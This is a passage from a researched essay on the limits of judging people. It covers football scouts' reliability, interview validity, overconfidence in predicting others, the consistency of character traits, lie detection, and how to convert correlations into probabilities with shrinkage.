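$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.37$ and four scouts, that gives 0.70. Lüdin, a researcher at the Swiss Federal Institute of Sport, advises academies to rely on several independent assessments made to agreed criteria. The assessments should be independent because scouts who talk at half-time may end up sharing one opinion. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all four scouts share, such as a preference for tall boys.

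Some of the disagreement is about what to look for. *Challenges and solutions to talent (de)selection and development*, published in November 2025, reports that Dutch scouts rated technical skill as the best predictor of future performance, while British academy staff put psychological qualities first. It also notes that a player can suit one club's style of play but not another's. Two scouts judging for different clubs could therefore disagree and both be right, but that can't explain disagreement between scouts from the same academy.

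### How scouts think they decide

The Dutch figures come from *How soccer scouts identify talented players* (Bergkamp, Frencken and colleagues, 2022). The researchers surveyed 125 scouts, asking at what age a scout can reliably predict whether a player has the potential to become a professional.

| Players the scout usually watches | Average age at which the scout thinks prediction becomes reliable |
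|---|---|
| Under-12 and younger | 13.6 |
| Under-13 to under-15 | 14.2 |
| Under-16 to under-18 | 15.0 |
| Adults | 16.8 |

Half of the scouts worked with the youngest group, and on average they thought their players were too young to predict. This is to their credit because it shows that people can make a selection without believing it is reliable. A scout may have to recommend an eleven-year-old because his club wants names. Bergkamp (2023), in *How scouts assess players*, asks whether clubs are sending scouts to judge players too early. A parent who hears that a club has chosen her son will probably not hear about the scout's doubts.

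Every group except the one that watched the youngest players put the age close to that of the players it watched. Perhaps scouts of older players have seen how much changes between 14 and 17, or perhaps people tend to think their own job is possible.

Most scouts described their method as systematic. About 74% said they usually or always judged players of the same age and position on the same attributes, and 69% said they rated the attributes separately. But 68% usually or always based the final prediction on an overall impression, while only 41% added up their separate ratings. The Swiss scouts relied on impressions even more, and 92% of them often or always used an overall impression to reach their final view.

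Bergkamp, Meijer and colleagues (2022) tested whether scouts judge better when they give separate ratings on a form and add them up. In their study, 96 coaches and scouts rated the performance of adult professionals. According to the summary in *Disagreement between talent scouts*, reliability was poor, validity was small to moderate, and more structure improved neither.

The Dutch under-13 match suggests why a form may not help. Those scouts rated seven attributes, and the average of the seven was no more reliable than the overall score for current performance and barely more reliable for potential. The seven ratings were so highly correlated that their average was almost the same as the scout's overall impression. A scout who likes a boy can give him an 8 for passing, defending and positioning alike, and the form will add very little.

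### Interviews with a script and without one

In hiring, structure does seem to help. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale, whereas in an unstructured one the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind. No two players face the same situations in a football match, which may be part of why forms help scouts less than they help interviewers.

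For many years the standard estimates came from Schmidt and Hunter (1998), who put the validity of interviews for predicting job performance at 0.51 if structured and 0.38 if unstructured. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered these to 0.42 and 0.19. Even so, structured interviews had the highest validity of all the selection methods it considered, including intelligence tests.

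The two sets of estimates differ mainly in how much they correct for range restriction, which arises because employers see job performance only for the people they hired. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers raised the correlations too much. Many validity studies test current employees, whom the company chose by other means. Their scores on a new test vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so a correction based on studies of applicants is too large for them.

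Oh, Le and Roth (2023) object that range restriction can be considerable among existing employees too, and that leaving it uncorrected understates validity. The disagreement matters a great deal to an employer deciding which test to buy, but less for a statement about one candidate. With a validity of 0.51, the better-rated of two candidates would be the better worker about 67% of the time, and with 0.42, about 64%. The gap is wider for unstructured interviews, with 62% on the old estimate and 56% on the new one. Even on the old estimate, an interviewer who felt 90% sure after an ordinary conversation would be badly overconfident.

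Accuracy also varies a lot around these averages, both between jobs and between interviews. An employer with a carefully designed interview may do considerably better than the average of 0.42, and one who just reads questions off a sheet may do worse.

### More to go on, and more confidence

The classic experiment on confidence in judging people is Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). He gave 32 judges the true life story of a young man in four instalments. Eight were clinical psychologists, and the others were psychology students. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's behaviour and attitudes, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

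| After instalment | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 26% |
| 2 | 39% | 23% |
| 3 | 46% | 28% |
| 4 | 53% | 28% |

The judges started out slightly overconfident and ended up believing they were right nearly twice as often as they were. The psychologists did no better than the students. As the story went on, the judges changed fewer answers, so the new material mostly made them surer of what they already thought.

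Oskamp used only one life story, and his questions were very hard. People tend to be most overconfident on hard questions, so the gap of 25 percentage points between confidence and accuracy may be smaller elsewhere. The more general worry is that people grew more confident as they read more, while their accuracy barely changed.

In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) found something similar with interviews. Students predicted the grades of two fellow students. They had useful background information on both, including past grades, and interviewed one of them. Some interviewees secretly gave random answers, choosing yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words in each question.

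None of the interviewers noticed that some answers were random, and they formed impressions from those answers just as confidently as from honest ones. Their predictions were worse for the students they had interviewed than for those they hadn't, because the interview distracted them from past grades, which predicted quite well. In a later study by the same researchers, people said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview.

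The judges were students, and grades are unusually easy to predict from earlier grades. An interview for a job with no such record might do less damage. But the interviewers felt they had learned something even from random interviews, which contain no information. A manager who pastes an interview transcript into a chatbot is giving it the same kind of material, and a longer transcript would not justify a more confident verdict.

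In *Overconfidence in Personnel Selection*, Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid (2016) ran their first two studies with people who make hiring decisions. Some predicted candidates' job performance from standardised test scores alone. Others, who saw the same scores plus information from an unstructured interview, were more overconfident. In a third study, students bet on their predictions, and the more overconfident students won less money.

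These experiments compared the judges' stated confidence with what happened. There is much less evidence of this kind from sport. The scouts at the Dutch under-13 match rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged 3.7 for current performance and 3.6 for potential, although they found potential harder to judge and agreed less about it. This suggests their confidence didn't fall as much as it should have. We can't tell from these ratings whether they were overconfident, because a 3.6 doesn't correspond to a known percentage and the boys haven't grown up yet.

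The handball coaches never stated their confidence. Half of the girls who became professionals weren't on the national coaches' list, but the coaches had to name 14 players and may have had serious doubts about several of them. As with draft trades, we can't tell from their choices how sure they were.

### Why a simple rule is hard to beat

Someone who has several pieces of information about a candidate can weigh them mentally or combine them with a fixed rule, such as averaging the scores. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared the two approaches in medicine and psychology. Rules were about 10% more accurate on average. The two approaches differed little in many of the studies, and the experts were clearly more accurate in only a few. For job performance, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) found an average validity of 0.44 when a rule combined the information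 and 0.28 when a person did.

Experts judge less accurately than rules even when the rules use the experts' own weights. Psychologists study this with the lens model, which *A uniform approach for advancing athlete assessment* recommends for use in sport. A researcher gives a judge many cases described by the same few numbers, works out how much weight the judge gives each number on average, and builds a rule that applies those weights every time.

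In Stroemer's (2024) master's thesis, *Can Soccer Scouts Identify Talent Better Than Laypeople?*, 18 scouts at the Dutch club FC Groningen and 50 laypeople with some interest in football rated the value of 50 real defenders. The participants saw each player's scores for tackling, interceptions, sprinting speed and game insight. Stroemer compared their ratings with the players' market values.

| | Scouts | Laypeople |
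|---|---|---|
| Average validity of the judge | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Average validity of a rule based on the judge's own weights | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Validity of the best possible weights | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Every scout did worse than the rule based on his own ratings, and so did all but one of the laypeople. The standard lens-model equation shows where the loss comes from:

$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

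Here $R_e$ is the validity of the best weights, $G$ is how closely the judge's weights match them, and $R_s$ is how consistently the judge applies his own weights. $C$ represents anything useful the judge sees beyond the weighted scores, so if experts have a special skill at spotting talent, it should appear in $C$.

For the average scout, the first part is $0.87 \times 0.77 \times 0.92$, or about 0.62. The second part subtracts 0.01, because the scouts' average $C$ was slightly negative, leaving 0.61. A scout might give speed a lot of weight for one defender and less for the next, for no good reason. A rule that always applies the scout's own weights removes that variation, so the 0.92 becomes 1 and validity rises to 0.67.

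A rule also removes anything useful in the variation. For the average scout to match his own rule, $C$ would have to be about 0.21, but the highest value for any scout was 0.14.

The test put the scouts at a disadvantage, though. Stroemer used profiles from an earlier study in which the researcher had removed unusual players so that the four scores would predict market value well. This left little for expert judgment to add. The scouts also had only numbers, when their job is to watch people play. The results are good evidence that scouts combine numbers inconsistently, but they don't show that a layperson at a match would see as much as a scout does.

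### The case for the expert's eye

Defenders of expert judgment argue that a player's skills interact in ways a formula can't capture. An experienced scout who sees a fast defender with poor positioning may remember a similar player who improved quickly after coaching. Stroemer notes that most of the evidence for this comes from interviews with scouts about how they work, and people are often wrong about how they make decisions.

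A better argument is that coaches notice things the tests miss, such as whether a boy looks over his shoulder before he receives a pass. In the German football data, the coaches' ratings of tactical skill measured something like this, and they were among the best predictors Höner and colleagues had. In the three younger age groups, adding the coaches' ratings to the tests raised the explained variation by four to six percentage points. A statistical model, not the coaches, combined the ratings with the test results.

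Spielverlagerung (2021), a football analysis site, recommends much the same division of labour. It argues that scouts who only collect information will often duplicate the data at greater cost and with more noise. It considers scouts useful when they supply context that the data miss and make predictions that a club can weigh alongside other sources.

In baseball, good scouting can be a competitive advantage now that every team has robust data, according to FanGraphs' *Scouting in the Age of Machines* (2026). This could be true even if scouts are less accurate than the data. Suppose every team has statistics with a validity of 0.40, and one team also has a scout whose ratings have a validity of only 0.25 but are unrelated to the statistics. The best combination of the two has a validity of $\sqrt{0.40^2 + 0.25^2}$, or about 0.47. A scout with a validity of 0.40 who only repeated the statistics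 would add nothing.

Experts can also know about rare events that no formula includes. If a scout learns that a boy broke his leg yesterday, he should ignore the formula's forecast for next month. But experts who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to make too many exceptions. A club can check whether a scout's changes improve the forecasts by recording both the formula's forecast and his revised one, and seeing later which was closer.

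Kahneman and Klein, psychologists who long disagreed about expert intuition, named two conditions for trusting it: the environment has to be regular enough to learn from, and the expert has to get feedback. Stroemer applies these conditions to scouting. Youth football meets neither of them well. A scout who recommends an eleven-year-old may wait a decade to find out whether he was right, and he may never hear what became of the boys he turned down. Spielverlagerung suggests that scouts make their predictions systematically, so that clubs can check them against the results. Without such a record, a scout can't know whether the players he calls certain to succeed do so 90% of the time or 58%.

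## How far can a person's character be judged?

A scout can check a judgment of a boy's ability by waiting to see whether he signs a professional contract, but no comparable event shows whether a colleague is honest.

Suppose a café owner wants to know whether a potential business partner is honest. The owner could look at the woman's tax returns, how she handles cash, or what she tells customers about the age of the cake. These may point in different directions, and nobody has settled how much each should count. Psychologists often rely on the opinions of people who know the person being judged, but those opinions conflict too. According to PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions*, Victoria Pringle and colleagues divide impressions of a person's morality into the part that she and her acquaintances share, the part that only she sees, and the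 part that only they see. If she thinks she is honest and her friends don't, there is no record that settles who is right.

A person's conduct may vary from one situation to another. A shop employee might never steal from the till but still lie to suppliers. People also hide what counts against them. A slow runner can't hide his time from a stopwatch, but an employee who steals from the till will wait until the owner has gone home.

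### Do people behave consistently?

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested whether schoolchildren who were honest in one setting were honest in others. They gave the children chances to cheat, for example on a test and at a game. Helzer, Furr and colleagues (2014) write in *Agreement on the perception of moral character* that cheating in one setting predicted cheating in another, but that researchers saw the link as modest at best.

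When psychologists measured how well people's behaviour in one situation correlated with their behaviour in another, the correlations were usually low, though not zero. Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* made this a problem for the whole of personality psychology, which had assumed that people's ranking on a trait would be stable, so that the most conscientious child in the classroom would also be the most conscientious at home. Mischel later wrote that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong places, and he came to think that people are consistent in how they respond to particular situations. For example, a boy may lie whenever he fears punishment but never to win a game. Anyone who knows this pattern can predict his behaviour quite well, but "dishonest" is a poor description of it.

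The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris went further and argued that most people have no traits that hold across very different situations. Many philosophers since Aristotle have treated virtues as traits of this kind, which *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* calls "global" character traits. Harman and Doris relied partly on experiments in which small changes of circumstance had large effects on behavior. In one, by Darley and Batson (1973), trainee priests on their way to give a talk were much less likely to stop for a man slumped in a doorway if they had been told they were late. Harman argued that two people differ in character only if they would act differently in the same circumstances. If nearly everyone stops when they have time and hurries past when they don't, calling someone "helpful" explains very little about what they do. Doris wrote, crudely by his own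 admission, that "people typically lack character", but he allowed for narrow traits, such as being honest about money among friends.

Helzer and colleagues object that a situation's strong effect on behavior doesn't disprove that traits exist. Hot weather makes everyone drink more water, but the same people may still drink the most. Evidence that people's rankings change from one situation to the next would count against traits, so the low correlations matter more to this dispute than the study of trainee priests does.

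### One act and twenty acts

The psychologist Seymour Epstein answered Mischel in 1979 by arguing that researchers expected too much of single acts. One chance to cheat is a poor measure of honesty, just as one exam question is a poor measure of mathematical ability. Averaging behavior over many occasions helps because chance circumstances, such as a headache or an open cash drawer, tend to cancel out.

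The formula for combining several scouts' ratings, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, works for acts too. Suppose any two acts correlate at 0.2. The average over 20 acts then has a reliability of

$$\rho_{20} = \frac{20 \times 0.2}{1 + 19 \times 0.2} = \frac{4}{4.8} \approx 0.83$$

If single acts correlate with each other at 0.2, people's averages over 20 acts would correlate at 0.83 with their averages over another 20. Their averages would predict a single further act much less well, with a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.83}$, or about 0.41.

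| What the observer knows | What the observer predicts | Correlation | How often the person with the better record does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 act | 1 other act | 0.20 | 56% |
| 20 acts | 1 other act | 0.41 | 63% |
| 20 acts | The average of 20 other acts | 0.83 | 81% |

The last column compares two people chosen at random and assumes that behaviour follows a bell curve. Even an unlimited record of someone's behaviour would raise the 63% only to 65%, because the next act depends so much on the situation.

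People's reports of their feelings in daily life show the same pattern. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, collected reports from 42 people at 3,512 randomly chosen moments. Single responses were rarely very consistent across situations, but people's averages tended to be highly stable and consistent. However, a person's average mood may be more stable than their honesty.

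William Fleeson, one of Helzer's co-authors, defines a trait as the whole distribution of a person's behaviour over time, with an average and a spread. The distributions of honest and dishonest people overlap, because honest people tell some lies and dishonest people tell the truth most of the day, but their averages differ. In the example above, lasting differences between people account for 20% of the variation in single acts, and the occasion accounts for the other 80%. By this definition, "she is honest" describes her average, so one lie doesn't refute it.

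Doris could reply that the café owner needs to know what her partner will do on the one day when money is short and nobody is looking, rather than on average. The second row of the table applies to that day. Averaging also works only if the 20 acts are a fair sample. Twenty honest days at a closely watched till are good evidence only of how someone behaves at a closely watched till. Averaging counters the claim that traits don't exist, but it doesn't allow confident predictions of single acts.

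### How an observer can go wrong

A person can judge someone's character by averaging their acts only if she has seen those acts and understood them. The psychologist David Funder describes four steps between a trait and an accurate judgment of it. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, use his account to organise a review of ratings of more than 44,000 people.

| Step | What has to happen | How it could fail in the café |
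|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The person does something that reflects the trait | The owner counts the till every hour, so a thief behaves like everyone else |
| Availability | The observer is in a position to see it | The partner takes money only after closing |
| Detection | The observer notices it | The owner is busy and overlooks a missing receipt |
| Utilisation | The observer interprets it correctly | The owner spots the missing receipt and blames the new waiter |

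All four steps have to succeed. If each one passed on 80% of the useful information, only about 41% would reach the final judgment.

Connelly and Ones compared observers' ratings of people's traits with those people's ratings of themselves. Single observers did worst on agreeableness, which covers warmth and consideration for others, but after correction for disagreement between observers, it came out only slightly below the other traits. The evidence was apparently available, and observers interpreted it differently, perhaps depending on how much they liked the person. So concealment, a failure of availability, doesn't seem to be the main problem in judging agreeableness, even though people admire or condemn it. Concealment is a bigger problem in judging whether someone steals, because a thief has far more reason to hide what she does than a grumpy colleague has.

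### What acquaintances agree on

Funder's usual tests of a personality judgment are whether judges agree on it and whether it predicts behaviour. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, notes that a judgment that passes both is more likely to be correct, but not certain to be.

Helzer and colleagues applied the first test to moral character. In their study, 173 people rated themselves on 41 statements, such as "Tells the truth", and 493 of their friends, relatives and colleagues rated them on the same statements.

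| | Person and acquaintance | Two acquaintances |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character overall | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Highest single trait (temperance) | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Lowest single trait | 0.15 (compassion) | 0.09 (honesty) |

Honesty is harder to see at a dinner party than temperance, or self-control, and two acquaintances hardly agreed about a person's honesty at all. By the formula above, the owner would need to average about 40 acquaintances' opinions to reach a reliability of 0.80 for honesty, compared with about 13 for moral character overall. These estimates are rough, since agreement about moral character overall was 0.36 among acquaintances of people recruited from the local community but only 0.08 among acquaintances of students.

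The acquaintances may have judged carefully and still agreed little. A brother and a colleague may disagree about a woman's honesty because she is honest with only one of them. The people being rated also chose their own raters, and few would nominate someone they had cheated. Most ratings were high, which makes it hard to tell people apart.

Helzer and colleagues take the agreement they did find as evidence that character exists, because something in the person must be causing raters to agree. They considered whether raters might just like the same people, but adjusting for liking barely changed the figures. Shared mistakes, such as taking cheerfulness for honesty, are harder to rule out, as they are with scouts. Helzer and colleagues think such mistakes are unlikely, partly because other research links people's impressions to actual behaviour.

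Agreement can also be overstated when everyone describes the average person. Helzer and colleagues checked whether people and their acquaintances saw the same strengths and weaknesses in those people, such as more compassion than self-control. The match averaged 0.73 but fell to 0.32 when they removed what was typical of everybody. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* reports that well-acquainted pairs judged each other's morality reasonably well but also tended to assume that the other person was about as moral as they were.

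### Do observers' ratings predict anything?

Connelly and Ones applied the second test to ordinary personality traits, and observers did better than the people themselves. The clearest case is conscientiousness, meaning how organised, careful and hard-working someone is. One observer's rating correlated with job performance at 0.29, against 0.20 for self-ratings. For academic achievement the figure was 0.41, against 0.18 or 0.25 for self-ratings, depending on the review. (These figures include a correction for imperfect measures of performance.)

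Someone using an observer's rating with a validity of 0.29 to choose between two workers would pick the better one about 59% of the time. The job figures come from only seven samples, totaling 1,190 people, and most of the observers were colleagues. Connelly and Ones excluded cases where the same person rated both personality and performance, but a colleague may still rate someone as conscientious because of hearing that the boss is pleased with that person. In one study of 97 people, friends' ratings also predicted job performance better than self-ratings did, which suggests that observers' advantage doesn't come only from what colleagues hear at work.

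Outsiders don't have this advantage for every trait. Simine Vazire (2010) compared ratings by the person, by friends and by strangers with behaviour in laboratory tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and self-esteem, while their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. For traits such as talkativeness, all three kinds of judge did about equally well. She argues that this is because outsiders can't see feelings, and pride distorts people's views of their own desirable qualities. Honesty has both problems, since outsiders can't see a person's motives and people want to think well of their own.

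### How sure people are about each other

Acquaintances who know a little about a person should judge that person with moderate confidence. *The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990) reports five studies of how confident people actually are. Students predicted which of two responses another student would give in various situations, and stated a probability for each prediction. They were overconfident whether they were predicting for a roommate or for someone they had interviewed, and about both everyday behaviour and hypothetical dilemmas. To check that the stated probabilities reflected real beliefs, the researchers also let students choose between betting on a prediction and betting on a simple game of chance.

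The students were most overconfident when they were very sure and when they predicted something that most people wouldn't do. A student might feel certain that his roommate would return a lost wallet because he "knows what he's like", without asking how many students return wallets. Plous (1993), in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, puts the overconfidence at roughly 10 to 15 percent over more than 10,000 judgments, including some predictions people made about themselves.

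Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, asked whether people who know each other better are more accurate or only more confident. One member of each of 57 dating couples filled in questionnaires, and the other predicted the answers and estimated how many predictions matched exactly. (The sexual history figures come from 46 of the couples.)

| Questionnaire | Answers they thought they had right | Answers they had right |
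|---|---|---|
| Sexual history | 61% | 36% |
| Self-esteem | 66% | 44% |
| Abilities and attractiveness | 52% | 30% |
| Enjoyment of various activities | 59% | 29% |

Exact matches are a strict test, since a guess of 6 counts as wrong if the partner answered 7. Random guessing would have produced only 10% to 20% on the last three questionnaires, so the partners knew something. But they were also estimating exact matches, so the strictness doesn't explain the gap between their estimates and their results. Their confidence when they gave each answer was even higher, averaging 78% to 82%. They may have meant that each answer was roughly right, or they may have become more modest when they had to estimate how many matched.

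On three of the four questionnaires, more confident partners were barely more accurate on the main measure. Partners in longer or more committed relationships tended to be more confident but were rarely more accurate.

In a second study, 40 new college roommates predicted each other's answers at the start of term and again six weeks later. Their average confidence rose from 63% to 70%, but their accuracy rose only slightly, and that rise could have been due to chance. With so few students, the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement.

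Swann and Gill think that people become more confident in an impression as it grows richer. A woman who learns that her boyfriend goes to church and gives to charity may become surer that he has had few sexual partners, although neither fact shows it. The psychologists in Oskamp's study made a similar mistake when they grew more confident with each instalment of a stranger's life story.

### Catching a lie

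If the café owner asks her prospective partner whether she has ever stolen from an employer, she may not be able to tell whether the answer is true. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* reports the same 54% for adults judging children.

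These experiments usually include as many lies as truths, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines how that affects the results. The share of lies can greatly change how often an accusation is right. Suppose an owner hears 1,000 answers and only 100 are lies. She would flag 47 of the lies and 351 of the 900 truths, so about 12% of her accusations would be right. If she believed everybody, she would judge 90% of the answers correctly but catch no lies.

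People's confidence in their judgment of whether someone is lying is no guide to whether they are right. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, found an average correlation of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy across 18 samples, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Judges were more confident when they thought a statement was true, whether or not it was. However, adults judging children showed a small positive correlation between confidence and accuracy.

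Swann, Silvera and Proske (1995), in *On "knowing your partner"*, found the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy where a mistake could be dangerous. Participants were quite confident that they could tell when someone was lying about risky sexual behaviour, but they could not. In a second experiment, people who became more familiar with an HIV-positive person thought that person was less of a risk, despite an explicit warning.

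Hartwig and Bond, in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), used the lens model to test whether people fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few signs. They concluded that it is mainly because liars give few signs. An owner who is hiring would therefore gain less from training to watch an applicant's eyes than from phoning the applicant's last employer.

### What one act, one conversation and years of acquaintance support

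After seeing a person do something once, an AI system can report the act and slightly adjust what it expects the person to do next. Suppose 20% of people would keep the money if a cashier gave them too much change, 20% would pad an expense claim, and the correlation between the two acts is 0.2. Then 36% of those who kept the change would pad the claim, compared with 16% of those who gave it back. That difference may justify checking someone's receipts. But predicting that everyone who kept the change would pad a claim would be wrong 64% of the time. A serious fraud can justify a stronger conclusion, partly because it usually takes many deliberate acts over months.

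After one conversation, an observer can tell something about how outgoing a person is, but much less about whether she is kind or reliable. The figures below, from Connelly and Ones, show how closely one observer's ratings matched people's self-ratings.

| Observer | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Work colleague | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
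| Friend | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Spouse | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Written conversations seem to reveal especially little about character. Agreement between two strangers about a person's conscientiousness was 0.13 when they had only read her writing or chatted with her online, compared with 0.35 when they had watched and heard her behave naturally. Only three small samples used text, but text is usually all that a chatbot has. What a person says can be more useful than the impression she makes, because the owner can check it, for example by asking a bakery whether she managed it for six years as she said.

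Knowing someone for years helps in judging their character if the two people are close. Long-time colleagues' views of a person matched her view of herself little better than strangers' views did, except on agreeableness. A spouse's view matched far better, though part of that may come from hearing her describe herself. This is consistent with Swann and Gill's findings, because they compared longer and shorter relationships of the same kind. They cite evidence that accuracy improves early in a relationship and hardly at all after that, so a husband of twenty years may know his wife well and still be too sure of what she will do.

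Knowing someone for a long time helps most in predicting how they will act in situations the observer has seen many times. A shop owner who has shared a till with her partner for ten years, and counted it, can be fairly sure how the partner will handle the till. She has much less evidence for predicting what the partner will do with sole control of the accounts.

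## How much confidence can the evidence about a person justify?

Structured interview scores correlate with job performance at about 0.4, and a colleague's ratings of someone's conscientiousness at about 0.3. But a coach who asks about his midfielder wants to know how likely the boy is to do well. Two short formulas convert a correlation into that probability, provided that ratings and later performance both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship.

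### From a correlation to a probability

It is easiest to measure everything in standard deviations from the group's average. On a bell curve, about 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above average, and about 2% are more than two. If a scout rates a boy $z$ standard deviations above average, and the scout's ratings have validity $r$, then

$$\text{best estimate of his later standing} = r z, \qquad \text{remaining spread} = \sqrt{1-r^2}$$

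The first formula is the exact form of shrinkage. The second gives the standard deviation of later performance among the boys with that rating.

Suppose a scout whose ratings have a validity of 0.3 rates a boy two standard deviations above average. The best estimate of where the boy will end up is $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ standard deviations above average, and the spread around that estimate is $\sqrt{1-0.09}$, or about 0.95. Average is 0.63 spreads below the estimate, so on a bell curve he has a 74% chance of ending up above average. The top tenth begins 1.28 standard deviations above average, which is 0.71 spreads above his estimate, so he has a 24% chance of reaching it. The top hundredth begins at 2.33, or 1.81 spreads above his estimate, so he has a 3.5% chance of reaching that.

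| Validity | Best estimate | Chance of being above average | Chance of the top tenth | Chance of the top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 74% | 24% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 88% | 37% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 98% | 57% | 10% |

If a scout rates a boy in about the top 2% of his age group, it is fairly safe to say that he'll be better than most, but the claim that he'll be exceptional is probably false. Even if the scout's ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with later ability, which judges of people rarely achieve, nine out of ten boys rated this highly would not reach the top 1%.

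The range of likely outcomes for one person narrows slowly as validity rises. At a validity of 0.4, it is still 92% as wide as the range for the whole group. Kahneman and Tversky report in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) that many of their students found this hard to believe.

A coach may only want to know which of two players will do better. If he picks two at random, the chance that the higher-rated one turns out better is

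$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

If a scout's ratings have a validity (correlation with later performance) of 0.3, the higher-rated of two random players will turn out better 60% of the time. At a validity of 0.5, this rises to 67%. To be right about nine random pairs in ten, the scout would need a validity of 0.95. He can be more confident when the two ratings are far apart. At a validity of 0.5, the higher-rated player has a 79% chance of being better if the ratings differ by two standard deviations, but only 58% if they differ by half a standard deviation. Comparisons between NFL draft picks also justify more confidence when the picks are further apart.

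### Why intuitive forecasts are too extreme

People don't shift their estimates nearly far enough toward the average. Kahneman and Tversky describe an editor who thinks a manuscript impressed him more than 95% of those he has read. If asked to predict its sales, he will probably put the book in the top 5%. That would make sense only if his impressions predicted sales perfectly.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, showed two groups of people a counsellor's descriptions of college freshmen. Each description consisted of five adjectives, including ones like "intelligent, self-confident, well-read, hardworking". One group judged how impressive each description was compared with those of the rest of the class. The other predicted where each student would stand in the class at the end of the year. The predictions were about as extreme as the judgments, but they should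 have been much closer to the middle, because five adjectives can't reliably predict a year of grades.

In another experiment, people predicted students' grades from a single score. Some learned that the score came from a test of "mental concentration" whose results changed with mood and sleep. Their predictions were as extreme as those of people who believed the score was the student's class standing in grades. A third group, who believed the score measured sense of humour, made less extreme predictions, but these were still as extreme as a correlation of about 0.7 between the score and grades would justify.

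Experienced professionals also make predictions that are more extreme than their evidence justifies. Officers who selected candidates for the Israeli army's officer training predicted the final grades of more than 200 of them. The officers knew from research that the correlation between such predictions and actual performance was between 0.20 and 0.40. At a correlation of 0.3, their predictions should have varied only 30% as much as the real grades. Instead, they predicted top grades exactly as often as the school awarded them, and the only clear difference between the predicted and real distributions was that they predicted too few failures.

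Most people in these experiments never found out how their predictions turned out. *Coherence and correspondence in the psychological analysis of numerical predictions* (Ganzach, 2009) reviews experiments in which people made many predictions and learned the right answer after each one. When their first predictions were too extreme, later ones gradually became more moderate and approached the correct amount of shrinkage. So people can learn to shrink their estimates, but a youth scout who waits ten years for each answer has little chance to do so.

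Shrinkage doesn't change how people rank, so an employer who only wants to hire the best of five candidates can skip it. It matters when the employer decides how much to pay that candidate, or when a model predicts how much a person will achieve with their talent.

In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky correct an expert's prediction by asking how often he would correctly predict which of two cases does better. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000, and he thinks he would get 80% of such comparisons right. They convert the 80% into a rough validity of 0.6 and lower his estimate to 8,800.

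That conversion is cruder than necessary. Under the bell-curve assumption, getting 80% of pairs right corresponds to a validity of 0.81, which gives an estimate of about 10,500 copies. But if the publisher overrates himself and really gets 60% right, his validity is 0.31 and the estimate drops to about 6,500. Misjudging his own accuracy therefore matters more than the choice of formula. Kahneman and Tversky warn that people tend to remember the cases where a strong first impression proved right, and that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their procedure.

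A forecaster can name a few stars in advance only by wrongly naming many other people, so an expert's complaint that shrunken forecasts never predict a star is weak. It is weaker still if the forecaster states probabilities, because he can say that the boy has a 3.5% chance of reaching the top 1%, three and a half times the usual chance.

### The best of a hundred candidates

Choosing the top-rated candidate makes overestimation worse. If an employer interviews 100 people, the top-rated one will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean rating. If ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, the employer should expect her to perform only 0.75 standard deviations above average, and she has about a 22% chance of performing below average.

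The candidate with the highest rating is usually good, but she has usually been lucky as well, an effect known as the winner's curse. For example, the interviewer may have happened to ask about the one project that went perfectly. The more candidates there are, the more luck tends to raise the top rating.

| Candidates | Average rating of the top one | Her expected performance at a validity of 0.3 |
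|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.97 |

An employer who searches more widely gets a better worker, but the top candidate's rating also overstates her performance by more. Hiring her is still the right choice. Once the employer has multiplied her rating by the validity, he doesn't need to correct again for her having come first, because the formula already applies to every rating, including the highest. This depends on using the right validity and the right average.

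### Which average?

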